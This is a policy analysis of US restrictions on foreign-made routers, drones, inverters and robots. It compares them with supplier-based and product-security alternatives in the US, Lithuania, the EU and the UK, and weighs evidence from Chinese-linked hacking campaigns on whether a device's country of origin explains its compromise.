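The FCC first used the rule in October, within about ten days after it took effect. It barred two products from sale because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. *Covered List Roundup* points out that manufacturers may find the rule hard to follow, because no central list names every company whose parts trigger it. The entries include subsidiaries and affiliates, and the FCC warns that its published list of these is incomplete. A manufacturer may therefore have to trace a chip supplier's ownership through several levels.

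A chip from a Chinese company that nobody has listed does not trigger the rule.

### Conditional Approvals

Either the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a drone, router or inverter, but only the Department of War can exempt a robot. Router applicants must identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, give the nationality and country of residence of directors and senior executives, and disclose any foreign government's financing or influence. They must also give the country of origin of every component and name any supplier for which they have no alternative.

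Applicants must also explain why they do not already make the router in the United States. Their plan for moving production there must include expected spending over the next one to five years and name a person or office responsible for it. A company that knowingly misrepresents its affairs loses its approval and may not apply again.

Router approvals last up to 18 months. Producers can seek an extension, but they must report their progress on the plan they originally submitted. Drone approvals also used to expire, but since July 2026 they have continued indefinitely, as long as the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and passes updated vetting. Conventus Law reports that approvals for inverters and robots are also indefinite.

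Twenty-one companies had approvals for routers by September 9. The Department of War granted the first two, to Netgear and Adtran, about three weeks after the listing. Amazon's eero, Nokia and SpaceX followed, along with several Taiwanese manufacturers. Asus, one of the largest of these, received an approval that covers whole product lines, including its gaming and mesh routers, until March 6, 2028. Other approvals are much narrower; Vantiva's covers a single model. Eighteen companies had approvals for drones or drone equipment, and Husqvarna had the only one for robots. The FCC's list showed none for inverters.

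Legally, the FCC treats each approval as a finding that the device does not pose a risk to national security. It is odd for such a finding to expire after 18 months if the router has not changed. The time limit makes more sense as a way to keep pressure on companies to build American factories. The indefinite approvals apply the same pressure because they depend on the manufacturing plan.

### TP-Link

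TP-Link, which began in China and now has its headquarters in California, is the best-known router maker without an approval. It may be the top supplier of wireless routers to American homes and small businesses, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). As of that November 2026 report, TP-Link could still sell the models approved before March but could not import or sell its new Wi-Fi 8 routers.

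TP-Link has a second problem with the FCC. Hill (2026), in *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*, reports that the agency alleged that the company's documentation was inaccurate and its routers exceeded power limits. The FCC could make these radio compliance complaints about a manufacturer from any country, and they are not evidence of spying.

TP-Link plans to assemble routers in Mississippi, perhaps from early 2027, according to *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban* (Holt, 2026). The routers may still count as foreign-made, because production also includes design and development. Ars Technica expected the company to have trouble convincing officials that it is fully under American control.

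The government reviews applications in secret and does not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell what has held TP-Link back. It could be the company's Chinese origins, a weak manufacturing plan or something in the application that nobody has made public. The published list shows that many foreign router makers obtained approvals within six months. For them, a rule that formally covers every foreign country has worked more like a screening of suppliers, with a factory plan required for approval.

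### Updates for devices already approved

Adding foreign-made drones and routers to the Covered List nearly prevented their makers from fixing security flaws in devices already in use, because of an earlier FCC rule. In October 2025, when the list still contained no categories based on place of production, the FCC stopped allowing "permissive changes" to covered equipment that it had already approved. These are modifications, including software and firmware updates, that a company can make without applying for a new authorization.

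The FCC avoided this by waiving the rule. Its January 2026 waiver for drones ran to January 1, 2027, and its March waiver for routers ran to March 1, 2027. In May, the FCC extended both until at least January 1, 2029 (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver*, 2026). It issued a matching waiver for inverters and robots on the day it listed them.

The waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as security patches and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems. The May version also allows more substantial software changes, but the manufacturer must submit test results for them. It is less clear whether a manufacturer could use the waiver to add an unrelated new feature. The FCC's engineering office intends to recommend making the permission permanent, but the full commission may not agree. The waivers don't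 require manufacturers to write patches, so a manufacturer can stop updating a router even when updates are allowed.

Changes to hardware need a separate waiver, even when a manufacturer is only replacing a part that its supplier has discontinued. Wiley says the FCC has routinely granted these waivers for routers. According to Cooley, the change should not improve the device's performance, help the manufacturer market the device as a distinct model or replace an American component with a foreign one. In October 2026, the FCC granted Intel the first hardware waiver for robots, covering foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

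## The case for narrower limits, and the case for security rules that ignore origin

People who think the American listings go too far mostly propose one of two alternatives. Some would restrict only the suppliers that a hostile government could control, or just cut off those suppliers' remote access. Others would hold every device to the same security requirements, regardless of who made it. Each approach is already law in at least one jurisdiction.

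### Allies and adversaries

Advocates of narrower limits accept most of what the American security agencies say about China, but they think restrictions should cover only companies that Beijing can influence. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA accepts restrictions on ZTE's routers because the government made a specific finding about ZTE, but asks why a trusted company's router from Japan, Taiwan or Mexico should face the same restriction.

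CCIA warns that treating allies like adversaries pushes companies toward domestic production even when secure alternatives exist elsewhere. It estimates that the FCC's place-of-production rules could cost American industry and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years, and says targeted limits would achieve the same security at a fraction of the cost. The estimate comes from a group whose members would bear some of the cost. Reed, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons*, grants that some security worries are legitimate. But federal supply chain rules usually target particular countries of concern, and Reed wonders why that approach would not be enough for routers.

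The supply risk is a partial answer, but it does not explain why an ally's router would be more likely to spy on anyone.

### The American rule on connected cars

The Commerce Department already applies the narrower principle to cars. On January 14, 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in them. The bureau's *Connected Vehicles* explains that companies from these countries "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access". The router determination leaves out this argument from Chinese law.

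The connected-vehicle rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds and covers only two of their systems: the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, and the software that lets it drive itself. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*, the test is whether China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the company. A Chinese-owned carmaker is therefore restricted even if it builds its cars in Ohio, while a Japanese carmaker can keep building in Japan as long as the two systems have no ties to China or Russia. The FCC's router rule, by contrast, would treat a product made in Japan as a security risk.

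The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year. Cars already on the road are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), carmakers have needed an authorization since March 17, 2026 to use the covered software if a Chinese or Russian entity designed or supplied it.

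The bureau has since loosened the rule for suppliers it trusts. On June 18, 2026, it created an Approved Supplier Registry, which Akin's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026) describes. A carmaker can buy an otherwise prohibited product without asking permission if the registry lists both the supplier and that product. Commerce, which started with a rule about two countries, is now clearing individual products. This is probably more work for officials, but it gives a supplier with a harmless connection to China a way to sell to carmakers without opening an American factory.

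Commerce could in principle have used the same approach for routers. According to Morgan Lewis' *New FCC router rule signals shifting supply chain approach*, the administration is turning to the FCC's Covered List instead of Commerce's powers, which rest partly on an executive order President Trump signed in 2019. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the change raises serious questions about the purpose and future of the Commerce office responsible for those powers.

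### Lithuania's limit on remote access

Lithuania allows Chinese solar equipment but restricts its makers' remote access to it. Parliament passed a law imposing the restriction on November 12, 2024, by 79 votes to one with six abstentions, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024). The law covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. It bars companies from countries that Lithuania's national security strategy names as threats, including China, from having remote access that lets them adjust a plant's output or turn it on or off.

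pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* stresses that the law does not restrict the sale or installation of the equipment. If the danger lies in a live connection between a grid and a foreign company, cutting the connection removes much of it, and the owner keeps a cheap inverter that works.

Unlike the American listings, the law also covers equipment already in use. New plants had to comply from May 1, 2025 and existing ones by May 1, 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar wind storage devices* (2024). When parliament voted, Lithuania had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold, only some of which used Chinese control systems.

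The approach has two gaps. A home rooftop system usually has far less than 100 kilowatts of capacity, so the law leaves most households out. Inverters also still need firmware updates. According to pv Europe, the law applies to a maker's remote access for updates and maintenance "without involving a third party", which suggests that a local company can do this work instead. That company could unknowingly install a harmful update unless it can inspect the update first.

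Like the American listings, the law has supporters who stand to gain from it. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which lobbies for companies that compete with Chinese manufacturers, welcomes the law in *Lithuanian parliament bans remote access of companies from China to Lithuanian solar* as an answer to risks the council had itself publicized. But a limit on remote access helps those companies much less than a ban on sales would, so commercial advantage explains less of the policy.

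### The European Union's proposal on high-risk suppliers

On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader system as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). The original draft would let the Commission designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that these suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, public contracts and work on technical standards. Operators of critical infrastructure might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully.

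TechRepublic's *EU’s New Cybersecurity Act Could Ban High-Risk Suppliers* (2026) puts the number of sectors at 18. Under the January text, mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove high-risk components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The draft covers infrastructure and would not by itself stop a household from buying a Chinese router.

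National governments resisted parts of the plan. Jones Day reports that they asked for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers and that several doubted whether the EU had the legal power to act. An adviser to the EU's top court had recently concluded in the *Elisa Eesti* case that each country decides how to protect its national security. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that many governments wanted more say in decisions on suppliers and countries.

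The member states appear to have dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited by Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. They would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, and the effort to remove Huawei from critical systems continues. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence. The proposal was still not law in early December 2026.

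China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, had complained in April that the draft's concept of "non-technical risk" was highly subjective and arbitrary. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. Anyone with a camera can check whether it has a factory password, but a judgment about how much influence a government has over the camera's maker may depend on intelligence that officials cannot publish, leaving the company little chance to rebut it.

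The Commission is also working on a milder measure for inverters, which would withhold EU money from projects that use certain suppliers. A spokesperson told S&P Global that the work was "ongoing". A developer using only private money could presumably still choose a Chinese inverter.

### Resellers and shared components

Supplier limits are hard to enforce because a restricted company can supply chips for other companies' products or sell finished devices through a reseller under a different name. Hikvision and Dahua, for example, have long made cameras that other companies sell under their own brands. CCIA points out that a single product may be designed in the United States, assembled in a second country and contain chips and sensors from several more. CCIA uses this to argue against broad rules, but it also means that officials can't easily tell whether a narrow rule is working.

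The car rule deals with this by covering the sensitive parts as well as the finished vehicle, so carmakers must find out who wrote their software. That is reasonable to ask of an industry with a fairly small number of large companies and long supplier contracts, but much harder to ask of someone selling $30 cameras through an online marketplace under a brand that may not exist next year.

A ban on all foreign production avoids only some of this investigative work, since an American-made router could still contain chips from an unlisted Chinese company. Lithuania's approach is probably the least vulnerable to disguised products, because a plant's owner can in principle block outside connections to an inverter whatever its brand.

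### The R Street Institute's critique

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the router rule without endorsing either alternative. In the institute's *Router Autarky, Part I*, Nicholas Thielman argues that the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hackers exploited weak passwords, unpatched flaws and poor monitoring, none of which depends on where a device is made. Thielman adds that the rule leaves old routers in place while making newer and safer ones harder to buy.

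Thielman attributes the weaknesses to software and management, not hardware. This is a good argument against a rule based on where devices are built, but the agencies count design and development as part of production, so they also object to foreign firmware. To answer them fully, Thielman would have to show that the programmers' nationality makes no difference either.

Thielman also doubts that the government believes its own warning. Earlier in 2026, President Trump paused a plan to ban TP-Link routers ahead of a summit with Xi Jinping. Thielman argues that if imported routers are dangerous enough to justify banning all new ones, a ban should not be used in bargaining. A less cynical reading is that restricting a named supplier strains diplomatic relations, as Europe's retreat from naming China also suggests. A rule that names no supplier may therefore be easier to adopt, even when the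 evidence for it is weaker.

In R Street Institute's *Router Autarky, Part II* (2026), Thielman calls the policy "backdoor mercantilism", meaning protection for favored firms in the name of security. Companies with approvals face less competition and can charge more. Because router approvals last at most 18 months, officials get regular opportunities to demand favors in return for renewing them. Thielman notes that router makers lobbied Congress on cybersecurity and that several later received approvals, but concedes that this does not prove the government created the ban for their benefit. Twenty-one companies also held router approvals by September, a fairly large number for the cartel Thielman describes.

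Wallsten and Thielman both object to the procedure, because the FCC published the rule without first inviting public comment. Thielman thinks comments would probably have narrowed the rule. That is doubtful if they had gone only to the FCC, because the law requires the FCC to list whatever the security agencies identify. To narrow the rule, comments would have needed to reach those agencies before they made their determination.

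Thielman wants to replace the ban with private remedies, especially cyber insurance. Insurers charge careful customers less and can require better security as a condition of cover. The R Street Institute also warns that general security regulation could slow adaptation just when more capable AI models seem likely to make threats change faster.

Insurance makes sense for a business that expects to suffer the loss itself. It does little about a hijacked home router. Attackers can use the router to rob strangers or flood them with traffic, usually without the owner noticing. The owner has no reason to buy a policy, and an insurer has no reason to inspect the router. This is one of the better arguments for having the government set requirements directly.

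### The same requirements for every device

People who favor common security rules start with how attackers usually get in. A factory password is as easy to guess on an American camera as on a Chinese one, and Mirai's first version spread by guessing such passwords alone. A common rule would also cover devices that the FCC's place-of-production listings leave out, such as cameras and television boxes. Officials would not have to judge anyone's loyalties, and no country could complain that the rule singled it out.

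There is also an economic argument for a legal minimum standard of security. A shopper comparing two routers can see the price and the number of antennas but not the quality of the firmware. A maker that spends money on security therefore gets little reward for it, and a rival that spends nothing can charge less. A legal minimum takes away some of that price advantage.

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to most consumer connected devices since April 29, 2024. It makes three basic demands:

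- Each device must have a unique password, or let the user set one.
- The maker must publish a way to report security flaws.
- The maker must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

The law sets no minimum period for updates. A company that offered six months of updates would comply if it said so clearly, although it might lose customers. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

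The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much more. It covers almost all hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, wherever their makers are based. Its main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will have to design products securely, sell them with secure default settings and fix flaws for as long as they support the product. The support period will normally be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Security updates must generally be free.

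Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required makers to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the maker learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. This duty also covers products that went on sale before the Act's main requirements apply, including some already in use.

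Companies are still waiting for much of the technical detail. The first supporting standard appeared on November 18, 2026, about thirteen months before the main deadline, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard contains general principles, and more than 30 others are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular kinds of product. A router maker may therefore have to design its 2028 models before it knows exactly how to demonstrate compliance.

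The United States has comparable requirements for routers, which NIST published in 2024 as IR 8425A, but they are only recommendations. The security agencies took their definition of a router from IR 8425A, as Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List* shows, but they did not take their conditions for approval from it.

| | UK product security law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | NIST IR 8425A |
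| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding since April 2024 | Reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Passwords and access | Unique password, or one the user sets | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access | Access only for authorized people and equipment |
| Support period | Maker must state it, with no minimum | Normally at least five years | Maker should tell customers the terms and when support ends |
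| Reports of flaws | Public contact point | Public contact point, and notice to authorities of exploited flaws | Maker should be able to receive reports |
| Updates | Whatever the maker promises | Generally free security fixes throughout the support period | Secure way to update the software |

These rules partly answer Thielman's worry about slow adaptation. A ban on a particular kind of password could become outdated, but a duty to keep fixing flaws also covers the ones attackers find next. If AI helps attackers find more flaws, five years of free fixes will be worth more to a device's owner. The fixes will also cost the maker more, and some small companies may decide not to sell in Europe.

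### What became of the US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States also planned a voluntary label that would have let shoppers recognize a reasonably secure device. The FCC proposed the US Cyber Trust Mark in 2023 and chose UL Solutions, a testing company based in Illinois, to run the scheme. The White House wanted NIST's router requirements partly so that the label could use them.

In June 2025, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr announced an investigation of UL Solutions, which has 18 testing sites in China. The scheme stalled, and Techdirt's *Brendan Carr’s Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC ‘Internet Of Things’ (IOT) Device* (2025) found no sign of progress by September. The article is openly hostile to Carr and insists that there is no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. UL Solutions gave up its role as lead administrator that December.

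Carr's concern had some basis, since a laboratory that tests a device may learn about its weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. But the FCC could have addressed that by refusing test results from China. Concern about where some of the testers worked delayed a scheme for judging devices by their security. The label would probably have had modest effects anyway, because makers of the worst devices did not have to apply for it.

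### Updates after certification

A maker can still change a certified device with its next update, and a dishonest company may cheat on the test, as Videostrong did. Common security rules work best against carelessness and are weaker against a maker that intends harm or has orders from its government.

The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this problem because its duties continue after the sale. They also cover cloud services that a product needs, such as remote control of a smart lock or storage for a camera's recordings. A maker that sent out a harmful update would be breaking the law and could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. That threat should matter to a company that hopes to keep selling in Europe, but much less to a government that had decided to use the company's access in a war.

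The reporting duty has a similar limit. A maker must tell European authorities about a flaw only once it knows that someone is exploiting it or that a severe incident has occurred. China's two-day reporting rule has no such condition, so a Chinese company could obey both sets of rules and still tell Beijing about a flaw long before it had to tell anyone in Europe.

The European Commission does not treat common standards as a substitute for supplier limits. It argues in *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that supply chain security is no longer only about a product's technical security, because a supplier may also expose its customers to dependence and foreign interference. Even the Cyber Resilience Act allows authorities to consider non-technical risks when assessing how dangerous a product is. The proposed Cybersecurity Act would go further for 5G networks by barring testing bodies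 from certifying a high-risk supplier's equipment, however well it performed.

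## Whether a device's country of origin explains its compromise

The three positions on foreign hardware differ partly over whether attackers got into these devices because of where the devices came from. The American security agencies cited four hacking campaigns in the router determination but did not name the brands involved. Court papers, advisories and company reports name many of those brands and usually explain how the attackers got in.

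People who call a foreign device risky can mean at least three things. The maker may have put a hidden function in it. The maker may have carelessly left flaws that any outsider can use. Or the maker's government could take over the maker's lawful power to change the device through updates, even if the device is sound now. One device can have all three problems, but careless design is very weak evidence of hidden functions or of who controls the updates.

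### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who targeted American communications, energy, transport and water networks. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said they were positioning themselves to cause real-world harm in a conflict. To hide that they were working from China, the hackers relayed their traffic through a botnet of routers in American homes and small offices.

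In December 2023, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the botnet's malware from hundreds of these routers. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that were vulnerable because they had reached end of life. The fix was temporary, since a router could be infected again if its owner restarted it without taking other precautions.

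Cisco and NetGear are American companies. Their routers probably still count as foreign under the agencies' definition, because factories abroad make almost all consumer routers, mostly in Taiwan and China according to Quartz. But where the routers were built does not explain the break-ins, because the makers would have stopped updating them even if a plant in Ohio had built them with the same firmware.

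Old routers of certain models had a substantial chance of ending up in the botnet. The Hacker News (2024) cites an estimate by the security firm SecurityScorecard that the botnet had captured as many as 325 of 1,116 end-of-life Cisco routers in one product line, about 30%. When the FBI began removing the malware, the operators tried to rebuild. They targeted 2,100 NetGear ProSAFE devices in three days, about a third of those on the internet, according to *KV-botnet*, a report by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen. Cisco and NetGear sold these product lines mainly to small businesses, so the FCC's listing, which mainly covers home routers, might not apply to their successors.

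In April 2026, a month after the router listing, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, published an advisory on such botnets with agencies from nine other countries, including the FBI and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies again said that the routers Volt Typhoon used were vulnerable because they had reached end of life. They also wrote that Chinese-linked botnets take in "any vulnerable device they can exploit at scale", which suggests that the attackers have little preference about where a device was made.

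### Flax Typhoon

Flax Typhoon's botnet was far larger and more varied. Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, built and ran it. Its customers could control infected devices through an online application, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*. The FBI's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), a joint advisory, reports that the botnet had more than 260,000 devices in June 2024. Almost half were in the United States, and about 2,600 were in China.

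The infected products included devices from companies in Taiwan, China, Germany, Sweden, Japan, Latvia and the United States. TechRepublic's *China-Linked Attack Hits 260,000 Devices, FBI Confirms* lists routers from Asus, TP-Link and Zyxel, and cameras from D-Link, Hikvision, Mobotix, Axis and Panasonic, among others. heise online adds MikroTik, Synology and Ruckus.

The end of manufacturer support explains less in this case than it does for Volt Typhoon. The FBI thought manufacturers probably still supported many of the devices, although others had received no updates since as early as 2016. The operators got in through known flaws, so support protected a device only if its owner installed the fixes.

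Black Lotus Labs discovered the botnet and named it Raptor Train. Its researchers at first thought the operators were probably also using flaws that the makers did not know about. Michael Horka, one of the two analysts behind the research, later told a conference that this was unlikely, heise online reports.

The operators' reliance on flaws is also indirect evidence against the idea that hidden access is common in Chinese devices and that Chinese hackers use it freely. Integrity Technology Group had links to the Chinese government, and its botnet included devices from Hikvision and TP-Link. If Chinese makers routinely built in secret access for the state, a state contractor would hardly have needed a large collection of flaws to break into their products. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an intelligence service might save such access for something more important than a contractor's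 botnet.

### The password attacks

Of the four campaigns, the one Microsoft made public in October 2024 gives the strongest reason to blame a particular supplier. Attackers had been using hijacked routers to guess passwords for Microsoft customers' accounts since August 2023. According to Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024), an average of 8,000 routers were active at any one time, and most were made by TP-Link. Several Chinese groups used the stolen passwords, sometimes on the day they were stolen.

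But TP-Link may be the best-selling router brand in American homes. Even a botnet made up of randomly chosen routers would then include many TP-Link models, so the brand's share of this network means little unless it is compared with its share of all routers in use.

The network also spread beyond TP-Link devices. MITRE's *Quad7 Activity*, an entry in a public catalog of hacking campaigns, records a significant later increase in hijacked Asus routers. SC Media reports that the security company Sekoia also found Zyxel and D-Link equipment in the network. All three companies are Taiwanese, and Asus now holds one of the broadest Conditional Approvals for routers.

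When Microsoft published its account, it had not yet identified the flaw the attackers were using, and it did not report how many of the routers still received updates. This leaves more room for suspicion than in the other three campaigns. Under China's two-day reporting rule, the state could in principle have learned of a TP-Link flaw and passed it to hackers before customers had a fix. Microsoft presented no evidence that this happened, and a flaw the attackers had found themselves would have looked the same to its investigators.

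### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hackers concentrated on the large backbone routers of telephone and internet companies and the equipment that links those companies to their customers, and much less on home routers. The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from thirteen countries signed, warns that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world.

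The flaws the agencies list were in products from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti, all American companies. All the flaws were already public, and one of the Cisco flaws dated from 2018. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any flaw unknown to the maker. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on worldwide network compromises* likewise attributes the break-ins mainly to known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". The list may be incomplete, because the agencies also call the hackers' methods of entry "a critical information gap".

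In the router determination, the security agencies call the routers in this campaign foreign-produced. Cisco's contractors may well have assembled them abroad, but the listing does not cover this kind of equipment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* points out that the rule exempts routers used only in industrial, enterprise or military settings, even though some of the cited attacks targeted such routers.

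Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment, had been on the Covered List since March 2021. Keeping them out did not stop Chinese hackers from breaking into American-brand equipment, which suggests that a trusted brand offers little protection if a network operator leaves an old flaw unfixed. This is a weak argument for buying from Huawei, though, because China might not need to break into a network that a Chinese company had built and still maintained.

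| Campaign | Devices | Makers | Still receiving updates? | Reported way in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volt Typhoon | Hundreds of home and small-office routers | Mostly Cisco and NetGear (United States) | Mostly not | Flaws left unfixed after end of life |
| Flax Typhoon | More than 260,000 routers, cameras, storage devices and others | Many makers in Asia, Europe and the United States | Many probably were | Known flaws |
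| Password attacks | About 8,000 routers at a time | Mostly TP-Link (Chinese origins, now based in California), later many from Asus (Taiwan) | Not reported | A flaw not identified at the time |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecom and business network equipment | Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti (United States) | Not reported | Known flaws |

Investigators did not report a weakness planted by a manufacturer in any of the four campaigns. Attackers also don't need a manufacturer's cooperation. Russia makes very few of the world's routers, yet the Justice Department reported that Russian military intelligence controlled a botnet of hundreds of small-office routers, which a court-authorized operation neutralized in January 2024.

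### Devices sold already infected

Cheap Android television boxes are much better evidence for the supply-chain worry. In July 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed defendants, whom it believed to be in China, over a botnet called BadBox 2.0. Google said the botnet had infected more than 10 million television boxes and other devices running the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's security protections. The FBI had warned a month earlier that criminals either put malicious software on such products before they were bought or infected them through apps the buyer had to download during setup.

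Google's investigators went further with the 1.3 million boxes that the company announced in November 2026, and blamed a manufacturer, Videostrong. So hidden functions have already appeared in a mass-market product, on a far larger scale than Flax Typhoon's botnet.

It is less clear how much of this has to do with China. Most of the infected boxes came from there, but so do most electronics, including many that nobody has found to be infected. The infected boxes all had a low price and a supply chain in which a factory, software contractor or distributor could add something without the buyer's knowledge. An American company that sold boxes from the same factory under its own name could have sold infected ones too. A rule based on the place of production would at least have caught those boxes, unlike one based on the brand's nationality.

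The operators' known motive was money, and their fraud eventually exposed the botnets because it produced traffic that researchers could study. A function meant for sabotage might produce no traffic until someone used it. Researchers' success in finding criminal infections is therefore only modest evidence that they would find a sabotage function that a government had planted and not yet used.

### The radios in Chinese inverters

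The best-known claim of a hidden function in energy equipment comes from a Reuters story, Mcfarlane's *Ghost in the machine* (May 2025), about unlisted communication devices in Chinese inverters. The story reported that the discovery had led American energy officials to reassess the risk. It relied on two unnamed people and did not give the number of inverters the experts had examined. One source said that similar devices had turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. According to PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the worry was that someone could use these extra channels to bypass the firewalls that utilities use to block direct communication with China.

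The claim quickly became more certain as others repeated it. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, Republican members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that the Reuters investigation had "revealed" undisclosed communication devices in Chinese equipment across the country. They asked the department to block future imports of Chinese equipment for critical infrastructure, according to Canary Media's *Trump admin bans 'new' foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?*.

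A month later, the Department of Energy completed its own study. Its national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters, and in two of them the communications differed from the official documents. The department judged both differences to be unintentional and not malicious. Such mismatches likely occur because the documents often list only the communication features that the maker has switched on, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). A radio missing from the manual could be a standard part that the model doesn't use. That might also explain what Reuters' sources described, but the Reuters story has too little detail to be sure.

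The department's conclusion is narrower than some headlines suggested. Groom, who saw the report for Reuters, quotes it as finding "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined". This finding covers radios, not everything the firmware could do. The department gave the report only to some people in the energy industry, so outsiders can't check how it chose the inverters or how closely it looked at their software.

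The sample size also limits what the inspection can show. Suppose the laboratories picked 30 Chinese inverters at random and never missed a hidden radio. If one inverter in ten contained a radio, the chance of finding none would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the inspection is good evidence against hidden radios in a large share of inverters. If only one in a hundred contained one, the chance of finding none would be about 74%, so the inspection is very weak evidence against radios that rare. An attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would presumably put radios in a small share of inverters, or only in shipments for particular customers.

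An inspection also cannot rule out a harmful update later, and the Department of Energy seems to have accepted this. It warned that supply-chain threats persist and recommended more caution with parts from "foreign entities of concern," depending on who owns and controls the manufacturer and the installer. It also suggested analyzing firmware in detail and using American companies for maintenance. This advice is much closer to restricting particular suppliers than to banning all foreign hardware.

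The July 2026 listing of inverters does not strictly contradict the department's finding. In the passage of the determination that PV Tech quotes, the security agencies rely on the inverters' remote connectivity and do not claim that anyone found a hidden radio, so their argument does not depend on the Reuters story being true. But that story had helped create the political demand for a ban, and supporters who still cite it as proof of sabotage should also mention the 30 inverters.

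A similar alarm in Denmark faded faster. In May 2025, the trade body SolarPower Europe called for strict cybersecurity rules after undocumented components turned up in energy equipment imported into Denmark. Within weeks, Green Power Denmark, a Danish trade group, said the case was unrelated to the American reports and did not involve the solar sector.

### What would settle the question

The four campaigns are mostly evidence of careless design and poor maintenance. To learn whether foreign products are worse in this respect, researchers would need compromise rates by maker, adjusted for market share and age. Suppose one brand accounts for 60% of the routers in a botnet. If it also accounts for 60% of the comparable routers in use, its routers are no more likely than others to be hijacked. If it accounts for only 30%, its routers are 3.5 times as likely to be hijacked as those from other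 brands (60/30 divided by 40/70).

Market share has to be measured by routers in use, because a brand that sells well now may have sold few of the ten-year-old routers that attackers prefer. Researchers should also adjust for age, since old routers have more published flaws, but not for whether the maker still provides updates. If one company supports its routers for three years and another for ten, the difference in hijackings is partly the first company's fault, and adjusting for support would hide what the study was meant to find.

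SecurityScorecard's 30% figure is a start because it measures the share of routers compromised, not just the number. But it covers only one line of Cisco routers that the company no longer supports, which the researchers chose because they knew attackers were already using it. Comparing it with the rate for all TP-Link routers would therefore be unfair. A useful study would choose models before looking at infections and count uninfected devices as carefully as infected ones.

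It would be hard for even a very good study to test whether foreign manufacturing makes consumer routers easier to compromise, because there are hardly any American-made ones for comparison. Researchers could instead compare companies by where they write their firmware, which probably matters more to security than where the devices are assembled, but this would test only part of the agencies' definition of foreign production.

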